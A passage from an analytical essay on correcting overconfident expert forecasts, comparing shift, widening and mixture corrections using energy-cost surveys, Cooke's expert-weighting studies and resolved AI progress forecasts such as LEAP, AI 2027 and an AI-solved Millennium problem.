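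Experts can easily misread such questions. Wiser and colleagues worried that some would give the spread between good and bad sites instead of their uncertainty about the typical site, or would build the low cost from the 10% values of its five inputs, such as capital cost and project life. If the inputs vary independently and matter equally, the chance of a cost that low or lower is about 0.2%, not 10%.

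Coverage measured on only a few forecasts is weak evidence of how well calibrated an expert is. A calibrated expert's 80% ranges would usually contain between 13 and 19 of 20 independent outcomes. Experts who forecast the same cost are also scored against a single outcome, as in the central bank survey, so their results are not independent.

In most records, ranges contain the truth much less often than their stated probability implies. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time, and they found information technology professionals about as overconfident as students. For the COVID-19 forecasts mentioned earlier, the 75% ranges contained the truth 44% of the time for experts and 12% for non-experts, according to CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*.

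*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a blog post, explains how to turn such figures into a correction. If someone's 50% ranges contain the truth only 33% of the time, and the errors are normal, the ranges extend 0.43 standard deviations either side of the middle instead of 0.67, so they need to be about 1.6 times as wide. Ranges for a positive quantity, such as a cost, should be widened on a logarithmic scale. The last column below uses the same arithmetic.

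| Forecasters | Stated probability | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person in the blog post | 50% | 33% | 1.6 times |
| People in general (McKenzie and colleagues) | 90% | about 50% | 2.4 times |
| COVID-19 experts | 75% | 44% | 2.0 times |
| COVID-19 non-experts | 75% | 12% | 7.6 times |

The calculation assumes that every miss came from a range that was too narrow. That is implausible for the non-experts, whose ranges would need to be almost eight times as wide. More likely, many of them gave central estimates that were badly wrong.

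### Wind costs fell out of the range

Wiser's team had run a similar survey of 163 experts in 2015. Berkeley Lab's *Experts anticipate significant continued reductions in wind energy costs* (2016) reports median forecasts that costs would fall by 24–30% by 2030 and by 35–41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind power. Between 2014 and 2019, onshore costs fell by 28–36% and offshore costs by 28–49%. Both costs were then below the median expert's low scenario.

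If the panel was calibrated, each of these surprises had a 10% chance. The chance of both was 1% if onshore and offshore costs were independent, but close to 10% if they moved together. Both costs depend on steel prices and interest rates, so the joint probability lies somewhere in between, and the survey of 163 people is rather weak evidence of overconfidence.

The survey had told experts to ignore interest rates and material prices, both of which fell, but Wiser and colleagues estimate that allowing for them reduces the onshore forecast error by an amount equal to only about 5% of the cost. They suspect that the experts underestimated how much auctions, in which developers bid against each other for contracts, would push down prices. Turbines also grew faster than the experts had forecast. By 2019, 31% of the way through the forecast period, turbine capacity had already achieved 44–48%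 of the growth expected by 2030.

The experts had named larger turbines as the most important source of savings, so they anticipated how costs would fall but underestimated how quickly. Their forecast looks like one that needs a shift rather than a total miss. The size of the shift depends on the measure used. Turbines grew about one and a half times as fast as forecast, while costs fell about as far in five years as the experts had expected in sixteen.

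Extrapolating past cost trends would have been no more accurate than the experts' forecasts. Onshore costs had historically fallen by 10–20% with each doubling of the world's total wind capacity, but between 2014 and 2019 they fell by 35–46% per doubling. Offshore costs had risen from 2000 to 2014, so extrapolation would have predicted a further rise, while the experts correctly predicted a fall.

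The 2020 panel's cost forecasts for 2050 were lower than the 2015 panel's by 43% for onshore wind, 54% for turbines fixed to the seabed and 45% for floating ones. Almost all of the difference arose because the new panel started from the lower costs of 2019. It expected roughly the same percentage reductions as the old panel had in the low, middle and high scenarios. The new ranges were therefore lower but about as wide, in percentage terms, as the 2015 ranges that had just failed.

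In the 2015 survey, the more accurate experts were those who gave lower costs and left a bigger gap between their low and middle scenarios. This does not show that analysts should give such experts more weight, because costs fell so far that anyone with a lower or wider forecast was bound to score better, and a rise in costs might have favoured different people. The 2015 experts whom Wiser's team had picked out beforehand as leaders also did better on offshore wind, but in 2020 the leading group's forecasts were not statistically different from everyone else's.

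### Elicited ranges against simple models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the widest comparison so far, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They checked past expert forecasts of energy costs against actual costs in 2019, and did the same for forecasts from simple models given the data available when the experts made theirs. Some models used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The others used a version of Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year.

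CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which split water to make hydrogen. For five of the six, the middle forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual cost, so progress was faster than expected. But the models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' middle forecasts were closer to it for five of the six.

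The models had the same bias as the experts but still achieved better coverage. An analyst who had widened the experts' ranges would have captured more of the outcomes, even without knowing which way the experts were wrong. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

This does not prove that experts are worse than models in general. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a climate research centre that worked on the study, notes that the comparison covers at most ten years and few technologies, and that some of the elicited ranges did contain the outcome. The six costs are also correlated. The researchers think policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which would mean that several of the errors share a cause.

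The direction of the bias may partly come from the choice of technologies. The comparison needed both an expert forecast and an observed cost, so it could not include technologies that never reached the market. An expert who forecast a low cost for a device that nobody managed to build would have been far too optimistic, but that error would not appear in the data.

For the technologies that did succeed, though, the bias has lasted. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* says most energy models have overestimated the costs of renewables, and proposes ranges based on methods its researchers tested against the history of more than 50 technologies. In October 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many projections as too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations for the year 2000, by contrast,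 was too optimistic. A general correction for expert optimism would have improved their list but made the wind forecasts worse.

### Test questions and weights

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for testing experts before relying on their judgments. Experts answer the questions of interest and also test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If she is calibrated, 5% of the true answers to the test questions should fall below her 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above her 95th percentile. Her statistical accuracy is the probability that a calibrated expert's results would differ from those shares by at least as much as hers do.

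The test is lenient when there are few questions. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth on six of ten questions, with the true values split evenly above and below her medians, and the four misses split evenly above and below her ranges. Her score is about 0.10, which passes at the usual 5% level. If her ranges contained the truth on five questions, she would score about 0.01 and fail.

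*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters of the experts failed. An earlier version, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), reports that the best expert in a study typically scored at least 10,000 times as high as the worst. Most studies had at least one expert who passed.

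Cooke's method weights experts by their accuracy and by how narrow their ranges are. Cooke and colleagues tested it by setting the weights using 80% of the test questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. The weighted combination beat a plain average of the experts' distributions in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges. The weighted combination's average accuracy score was slightly lower than the plain average's, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. A calibrated forecaster would expect to score 0.5.

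Most of the individual experts were badly overconfident, but their plain average, or linear pool, showed no sign of overconfidence. An analyst who doubled the width of the pooled range would therefore probably have overcorrected. This evidence is limited, because a study with ten test questions leaves only two for each check, and two outcomes can reveal only gross errors.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst pools the experts' ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the true value. Averaging their distributions spreads the probability over both original ranges. In a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of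 their pooled distribution was close to the true figure of 200. Across all 49 studies, medians of pooled distributions were 46% closer to the truth than averages of medians, and weighting the experts by Cooke's method raised this to 65%.

The wind survey's published range also combines end points, since its low scenario is the median of the experts' low costs. Pooling the experts' 2015 distributions would have produced a longer lower tail, but the pool would probably still have put little weight on the actual costs, because the great majority of experts set even their low scenarios too high.

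Cooke and colleagues tested the suspicion, held by critics of weighting, that an expert's test score is mostly luck. They shuffled answers among the members of each panel, so that each invented expert had a random mixture of real people's answers. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions. If scores were luck, this should have happened in only two or three.

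Experts therefore differ in lasting ways, and a single widening factor or miss rate fits most panels poorly. However, the shuffling can't detect a miss that the experts share, because each shuffled panel contains the same answers to each question as the real one. The subjects are also far from technology costs. Many of the 49 studies concern volcanoes, disease or public health programmes, and their test questions, like those in tournaments, leave little time for a technical approach to fail.

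### Two sources of heavy tails

In the 1990s, the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter compared old measurements of physical quantities, and old projections of population and energy use, with later, more accurate figures. He divided each error by the uncertainty the original researchers had stated. Very large errors were far more common than a normal distribution predicts, even for physical constants measured by careful laboratories.

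A mix of hits and total misses would produce such a pattern. It would also arise if researchers underestimated their uncertainty by a factor that varies from case to case, which is the explanation Shlyakhter favoured. The table compares the two with a normal distribution. In the third column, the true spread is the stated spread times a factor that varies continuously from 1 upward and averages 1.8. In the last column, half of the forecasts state the correct spread, and for the other half the true spread is 2.4 times the stated one.

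| Error larger than | Normal | Spread varies smoothly | Two kinds of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stated standard deviations | 4.6% | 25% | 23% |
| 3 stated standard deviations | 0.3% | 10% | 11% |
| 5 stated standard deviations | 0.00006% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Distinguishing the last two columns would take many hundreds of outcomes. This difficulty isn't specific to the numbers chosen, because the Student's t distribution, which came close to matching a mixture in the earlier comparison of outcome percentiles, is itself a normal distribution with a randomly varying spread. Heavy tails therefore rule out a plain shift of normal errors, but they don't show that any forecast was worthless.

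Repeated answers from the same experts can help distinguish ranges that are too narrow from total misses. If the spread varies because some experts are careless, those experts' ranges will be too narrow on question after question. Total misses should be more sporadic, unless some experts are especially prone to them. Cooke's data suggest that most panels have lasting differences between experts, which alone can produce heavy tails in the pooled errors. Suppose a quarter of experts are calibrated, and outcomes for the rest are 2.5 times as spread out as they state. Then 17% of all outcomes fall more than three stated standard deviations from the expert's central estimate, though nobody has made a total miss. An analyst with test questions should therefore correct each expert's ranges first, then estimate a miss rate from the large errors that remain.

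### One range, three repairs

Suppose an expert forecasts that a battery will cost $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2035, with a 10% chance of less than $75 and a 10% chance of more than $133. This range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where we treat it as a normal distribution.

An analyst could shift the range by multiplying every cost by 0.8, on the grounds that such experts usually forecast too high. She could also double its width on the log scale, or keep 80% of the expert's distribution and give the other 20% to a broad component with an 80% range from $28 to $360. For simplicity, that component also has a median of $100 here. In practice, the component should come from the cost history of comparable technologies, not from the expert.

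| Repair | 1% point | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $59 | $75 | $100 | $133 |
| Shift | $47 | $60 | $80 | $107 |
| Widen | $35 | $56 | $100 | $178 |
| Add a broad component | $19 | $67 | $100 | $149 |

Adding the broad component moves the 10% and 90% points less than widening does, but it moves the extreme percentiles much further out. The next table shows how much each repair changes the log score for three possible outcomes.

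| Actual cost | Shift | Widen | Add a broad component |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| $70 | +1.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| $20 | +6.6 | +18.6 | +21.3 |

If the expert was nearly right, every correction worsens the score, and widening worsens it most. If the outcome is $70, the sort of error the wind experts made, the shift is clearly best and the broad component doesn't help at all. If the outcome is $20, perhaps because a different chemistry took over, the shift is nearly useless, but either widening or the broad component avoids a disastrous score.

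The choice between widening and adding a broad component depends on how often each kind of error occurs. To protect against surprises, widening loses 0.5 more than the broad component when the forecast is good, but it makes up that loss on moderate errors. Analysts can also combine the corrections, and the energy record gives some reason to shift the middle and fatten the tails together. Using the factor of 0.8 would be risky, though, because it would rest largely on one period in which several related costs fell.

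### Getting better ranges from the experts

Analysts can also try to correct a range before the expert submits it. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (2022) describes two experiments on overprecision, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. Some participants considered hypothetical bets on their answers, and others had to argue against their first estimates. Neither exercise helped much. Automatically widening people's initial ranges and then asking them to give their distributions again within the new limits worked better.

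This favours a simple multiplier over asking people to think harder. But the participants were answering general-knowledge questions, where errors usually come from poorly remembered facts. Technology forecasts can also be wrong because a government changes policy before the forecast date.

Another approach is based on the idea that technical specialists know too little about what happens outside the laboratory, so forecasts go back and forth between them and people who understand policy and technology adoption. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received none. The briefings address the weakness that auctions and climate policies exposed in the energy forecasts, and they may lead experts to include cases in which their own assumptions fail. Wider ranges are not necessarily better calibrated, though,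 and only a comparison with outcomes can show whether these were wide enough.

Survey format also affects the answers. Across 16 surveys about energy technologies, experts who answered in person gave wider ranges and more optimistic best cases than those who replied online or by post. Both wind surveys were online, and in 2015 wider ranges with lower best-case costs would have been closer to the truth.

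A more radical change is to stop asking experts for costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customizing. The analyst then uses the cost histories of similar technologies to estimate how quickly costs will fall. When they tested this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Very wide ranges would also overlap with almost any outcome, so this figure can't replace coverage at a stated probability. Still, the method has experts judge designs they can inspect and uses historical data to estimate the pace of progress, which the wind experts got wrong.

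## Evidence from AI forecasts that have come due

Judging an energy forecast can take a decade or more. Many AI forecasts can be checked within one to three years, and several groups have collected them with probabilities attached. They therefore allow a more direct comparison of a shift with a mixture model, though nearly all of them concern one technology during a period of unusually fast progress.

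### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those questions. The table, from the institute's summary of that report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

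| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The three benchmark results show only moderate errors, all in the same direction, which a shift could correct. The forecasters were predicting a score, so each figure is presumably the probability they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. For a calibrated panel, such figures average 50%. On this reading, the outcomes fell between the 56th and 79th percentiles of the experts' distributions, within a central 80% interval, and between the 80th and 93rd percentiles of the superforecasters'.

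On green technology, by contrast, the same forecasters were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for domain experts. The experts' forecast was 60 times too high, but if capture doubled every year, it would reach that level only about six years late.

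A single shift for all technology forecasts therefore fails, because moving them towards faster progress would improve the AI forecasts but worsen the climate ones. The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. A separate shift for energy would also be unreliable, since the wind experts of 2015 were too pessimistic.

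Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups beat educated members of the public by a wide margin, but they did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much better than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A correction has to do well on those questions too.

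### Olympiad gold under each correction

The Olympiad question is the tournament's clearest failure and shows how much the two corrections can differ. The mixture in the table uses a miss rate of 10% and a base rate of 50%.

| Correction | Superforecasters | Log score | Domain experts | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | −3.8 | 8.6% | −2.5 |
| Extremized with an exponent of 2 | 0.06% | −7.5 | 0.9% | −4.7 |
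| Mixture | 7.1% | −2.6 | 12.7% | −2.1 |

Extremizing lowers a probability of 1 in 43 to about 1 in 1,800, which doubles the log-score penalty. The mixture model improves the log score by 1.12.

This comparison favors the mixture because it includes only an event that happened. When an event with a 2.3% forecast does not happen, the mixture lowers the log score by 0.05. The gain on the Olympiad offsets the losses from about 22 such non-events. The mixture therefore beats the raw 2.3% forecast on the log score only if more than about 4.3% of events with that forecast happen. On the Brier score, the threshold is 4.7%.

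Across a hundred forecasts of 2.3%, the mixture would lose 2.7 in total log score if two events happened and gain 0.9 if five did. The tournament is too small to show which rate is closer to the truth. Restricting the mixture to AI milestones would probably raise the share that come true, but an analyst who chose that class after the Olympiad result would be using hindsight. AI milestones can also arrive late. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved as No, though AI passed that score within the next nine months.

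The 50% base rate is high for an event this ambitious. With a base rate of 10%, the mixture gives 3.1% instead of 7.1%, and breaks even if about 2.7% of such events happen. This makes the correction safer, but it would have left forecasters almost as surprised by the gold medal.

A shift that multiplies the odds by 3.2 also gives 7.1%, so we can't use the Olympiad question to choose between the two corrections. Their results differ for higher forecasts. The shift raises 50% to 76% and 90% to 97%, while the mixture leaves 50% unchanged and lowers 90% to 86%.

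### A year of forecasts from the expert panel

The Institute's later project, LEAP, asks a larger panel about AI every month. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. LEAP began in June 2025, so few of its questions have formally resolved, but AI has already reached several levels that panelists expected it to reach years later.

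The table draws on LEAP's reports and Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of programming problems. METR, a research organisation, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the system completes at a given success rate.

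| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

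Some of these results are noisier than they look. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out that the hard set had only 15 problems. Before the new result, four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The 14% forecast therefore meant about two problems, and the 33% score meant five. The question also counts the best score by any model, so luck can only raise it. Even so, the experts had expected a 33% score to come five years later, and Todd puts the best result at the end of 2025 at 53%.

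METR's figures have wide margins of error too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest time horizon at 50% success was about five hours in January 2026. Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of staying below about 40. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% interval around those 12 hours runs from 5.3 to 66, which is wider than her range for the end of the year. An analyst can't tell from this result whether she was off by half or by a factor of three.

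Extrapolating a simple trend again gives a different answer from the panel. Cotra reports that time horizons at 50% success had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. If horizons at 80% success follow the same trend, they will grow from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to 8 hours in early 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 8 hours by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028.

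### When a steady error looks like a total miss

All of these errors run in the same direction, as we would expect from a shift. They are large, but that may not rule a shift out. Todd forecast 32% for FrontierMath and the result was 94%, yet his explanation gives a reason to doubt that he misunderstood the subject. He had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

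Expressing benchmark scores as log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, extends his point to high scores. Suppose AI systems start at 2%, and experts expect the log odds to rise by 0.75 a year, but they rise by 1.5.

| Years after the forecast | Expected score | Actual score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8% | 4 points |
| 3 | 16% | 65% | 49 points |
| 5 | 46% | 97% | 51 points |

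The experts consistently expect progress at half its actual pace. The resulting error is barely visible after one year but looks like a total miss after three. Halving their forecast horizons would correct every row. An analyst who classifies benchmark forecasts as hits or misses by their error in percentage points will therefore label some as misses even when all of them underestimate the pace by the same factor.

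FrontierMath scores did not rise so steadily. In December 2024 the best score rose from 2% to a reported 24%, an increase of 2.7 in log odds. Over the next year it rose by another 0.7, to about 40%, and in the nine months after that by 3.2, to 94%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has also revised the problem set, so scores from different dates may not be strictly comparable. Still, this record is less surprising on the log-odds scale, although progress remains uneven.

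Todd's account of his errors shows why his future errors may differ in size. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would continue or progress would return to its older, slower trend, so he often forecast the midpoint. The faster trend continued, which made those forecasts too pessimistic. If progress had returned to the slower trend, the same method would have made him too optimistic by a similar amount. A shift fitted to his forecasts would therefore reflect which trend progress happened to follow, and he had already changed his method by the end of 2025.

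Other forecasters have also adjusted after early errors. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that benchmark scores landed far into the upper tail of forecasters' distributions, and that superforecasters did worst. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. A shift fitted to everyone's first-year errors would have overcorrected the researchers' second-year forecasts.

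In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than experts. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters had raised their estimates of the impact AI will have by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They also expected artificial general intelligence slightly earlier, with a median of 2047 against the experts' 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Applying a large upward shift to superforecasters' current forecasts because of their 2022 record may therefore correct for an error they have already fixed.

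### One multiplier for AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems that fully automate coding early in 2027 and develop into superintelligence by the end of that year. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario and concludes that quantitative progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. This single correction is equivalent to multiplying every forecast horizon by 1.54. It moves the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029, before any allowance for a later slowdown in computing growth.

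The individual measures vary widely around 65%:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. They reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
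- Coding time horizons moved at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' central model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

The average also depends on the weights. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but the authors preferred to average by category so that computing would not dominate. In October 2026, Todd put the pace at 70–90%. A multiplier reasonably summarizes a scenario in which everything happens somewhat late, but a forecaster who applied it to SWE-bench and revenue would have been badly wrong on both, in opposite directions.

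### Leaders who were too early

AI company leaders have mostly been too optimistic about timing. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months, so their forecast horizons need to be multiplied by between 1 and 3. LEAP's expert forecast for FrontierMath erred in the other direction. The result came sooner than expected, and the horizon needed to be multiplied by about 0.2 or less. A single shift fitted to both groups would cancel out much of both corrections.

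Bold public forecasts did worse in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so this record is weak evidence about company leaders' ordinary forecasts.

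The choice of measure can also reverse the direction of the error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with the length of research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, projections from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times too long for the two companies, and *AI 2027*'s were over 110 times too long. At two doublings a year, a factor of 33 equals two and a half years of progress.

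Naam's comparison is compatible with Todd's because METR's benchmark tasks are tidier than research inside a company. Forecasters can underestimate test scores and still overestimate how much unsupervised work AI will do. An analyst should therefore fit a shift using past forecasts of the same kind of outcome. Old forecasts of working prototypes, for example, are a poor guide to sales.

### Forecasters who were nearly right

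A survey by the website AI Digest shows that forecasters did not always underestimate AI, even in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 respondents' forecasts for the end of that year. Most respondents with AI experience were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last column gives the outcome minus the forecast in log odds.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in log odds |
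|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |

On RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research tasks and is scored on a different scale, the median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. The average of the four errors in the table is +0.3, and no single shift would have improved the forecasts for both SWE-bench and Cybench.

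Part of the Cybench error came from the survey itself. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told respondents the best score was 35%, unaware that a government test had already recorded 45%. If respondents had added the same amount in log odds to 45% as they added to 35%, they would have forecast 71%, and the error in percentage points would have been nearly halved.

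The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly due to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had responded by then. Later respondents gave higher forecasts, and the combined median was almost exactly right. The early respondents had lacked news that changed the starting point, and a shift or miss rate fitted to the combined forecasts would not show how badly they had done.

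Forecasts about AI's effects were more mixed. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that with the right one they would still have forecast at most about $19 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

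The survey also allows a small test of the shift that matched the mixture on the Olympiad question. Respondents gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomous behaviour. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The shift multiplies the odds by 3.2, which raises the forecasts to 83%, 58% and 86% and improves the total log score by 1.26. The mixture changes each forecast by two points or less and improves the total by 0.02.

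This result favours a shift, but three related ratings by one company are weak evidence. Grading was also awkward because OpenAI revised its risk framework in April 2025 and Binksmith and colleagues had expected the weapons question to be impossible to settle.

In an earlier review covering a longer record of its resolved AI questions, Metaculus found that its yes/no forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. It did better on numerical questions. The forecasts contained some information, so a correction that discarded them as misses would have reduced accuracy.

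### The Millennium problems

The strongest case for calling a forecast completely wrong comes from mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each.

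OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems on September 8. An internal AI system proved that solutions to the equations describing fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point at which smooth motion breaks down. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

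To correct the researchers' forecast, a shift would have to multiply its horizon of about 29 years by 0.06, shortening it to less than two years. No other AI forecast discussed here clearly needs such an extreme correction. The same factor would move LEAP's median date for artificial general intelligence from 2050 to late 2027, while *AI 2027*'s factor of 1.54 would move it to the 2060s. There is no reason to expect either factor to fit LEAP's forecast, because each comes from different people answering a different question.

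A shift also leaves forecasts in their original order, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have got that order wrong. They expected AI to play Angry Birds at human level well before it could prove publishable theorems.

LEAP's panelists explained their forecasts, so their reasons can be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many experts with low forecasts doubted that current AI methods could produce the required conceptual breakthroughs, and several said AI would need entirely new designs. Others noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

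If the doubt about current methods was wrong, the dates based on it were total misses. Todd describes making a similar mistake. He gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He attributes his benchmark errors mostly to misjudging the pace, so he seems to have made both kinds of error.

OpenAI set its model to work on all six Millennium Prize problems then open. The researcher Noam Brown said they had not expected it to solve any, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). As many as 10,000 AI agents worked at once for about 88 hours. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so the Navier–Stokes proof was not an isolated lucky result.

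A quarter of LEAP's experts gave this at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Many of them cited a statement from Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The false assumption was therefore widespread but not universal, and the panel's median does not show this disagreement.

LEAP's question can't yet count as a failed forecast because of its resolution rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A proof announced in September 2026 could therefore count in September 2028 at the earliest. The question, which was forecast at 10% by 2027, will almost certainly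 resolve as No, even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Panelists who overlooked it may have given higher answers for 2027 without being more optimistic about AI. Sceptics about AI will look well calibrated if an analyst scores the 2027 forecasts by the official rule, but completely wrong if she scores them by the date of the proof.

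Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Whether the AI worked independently may be hard to settle, because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI denies that its system saw their work before they released it, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

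### How many separate errors there were

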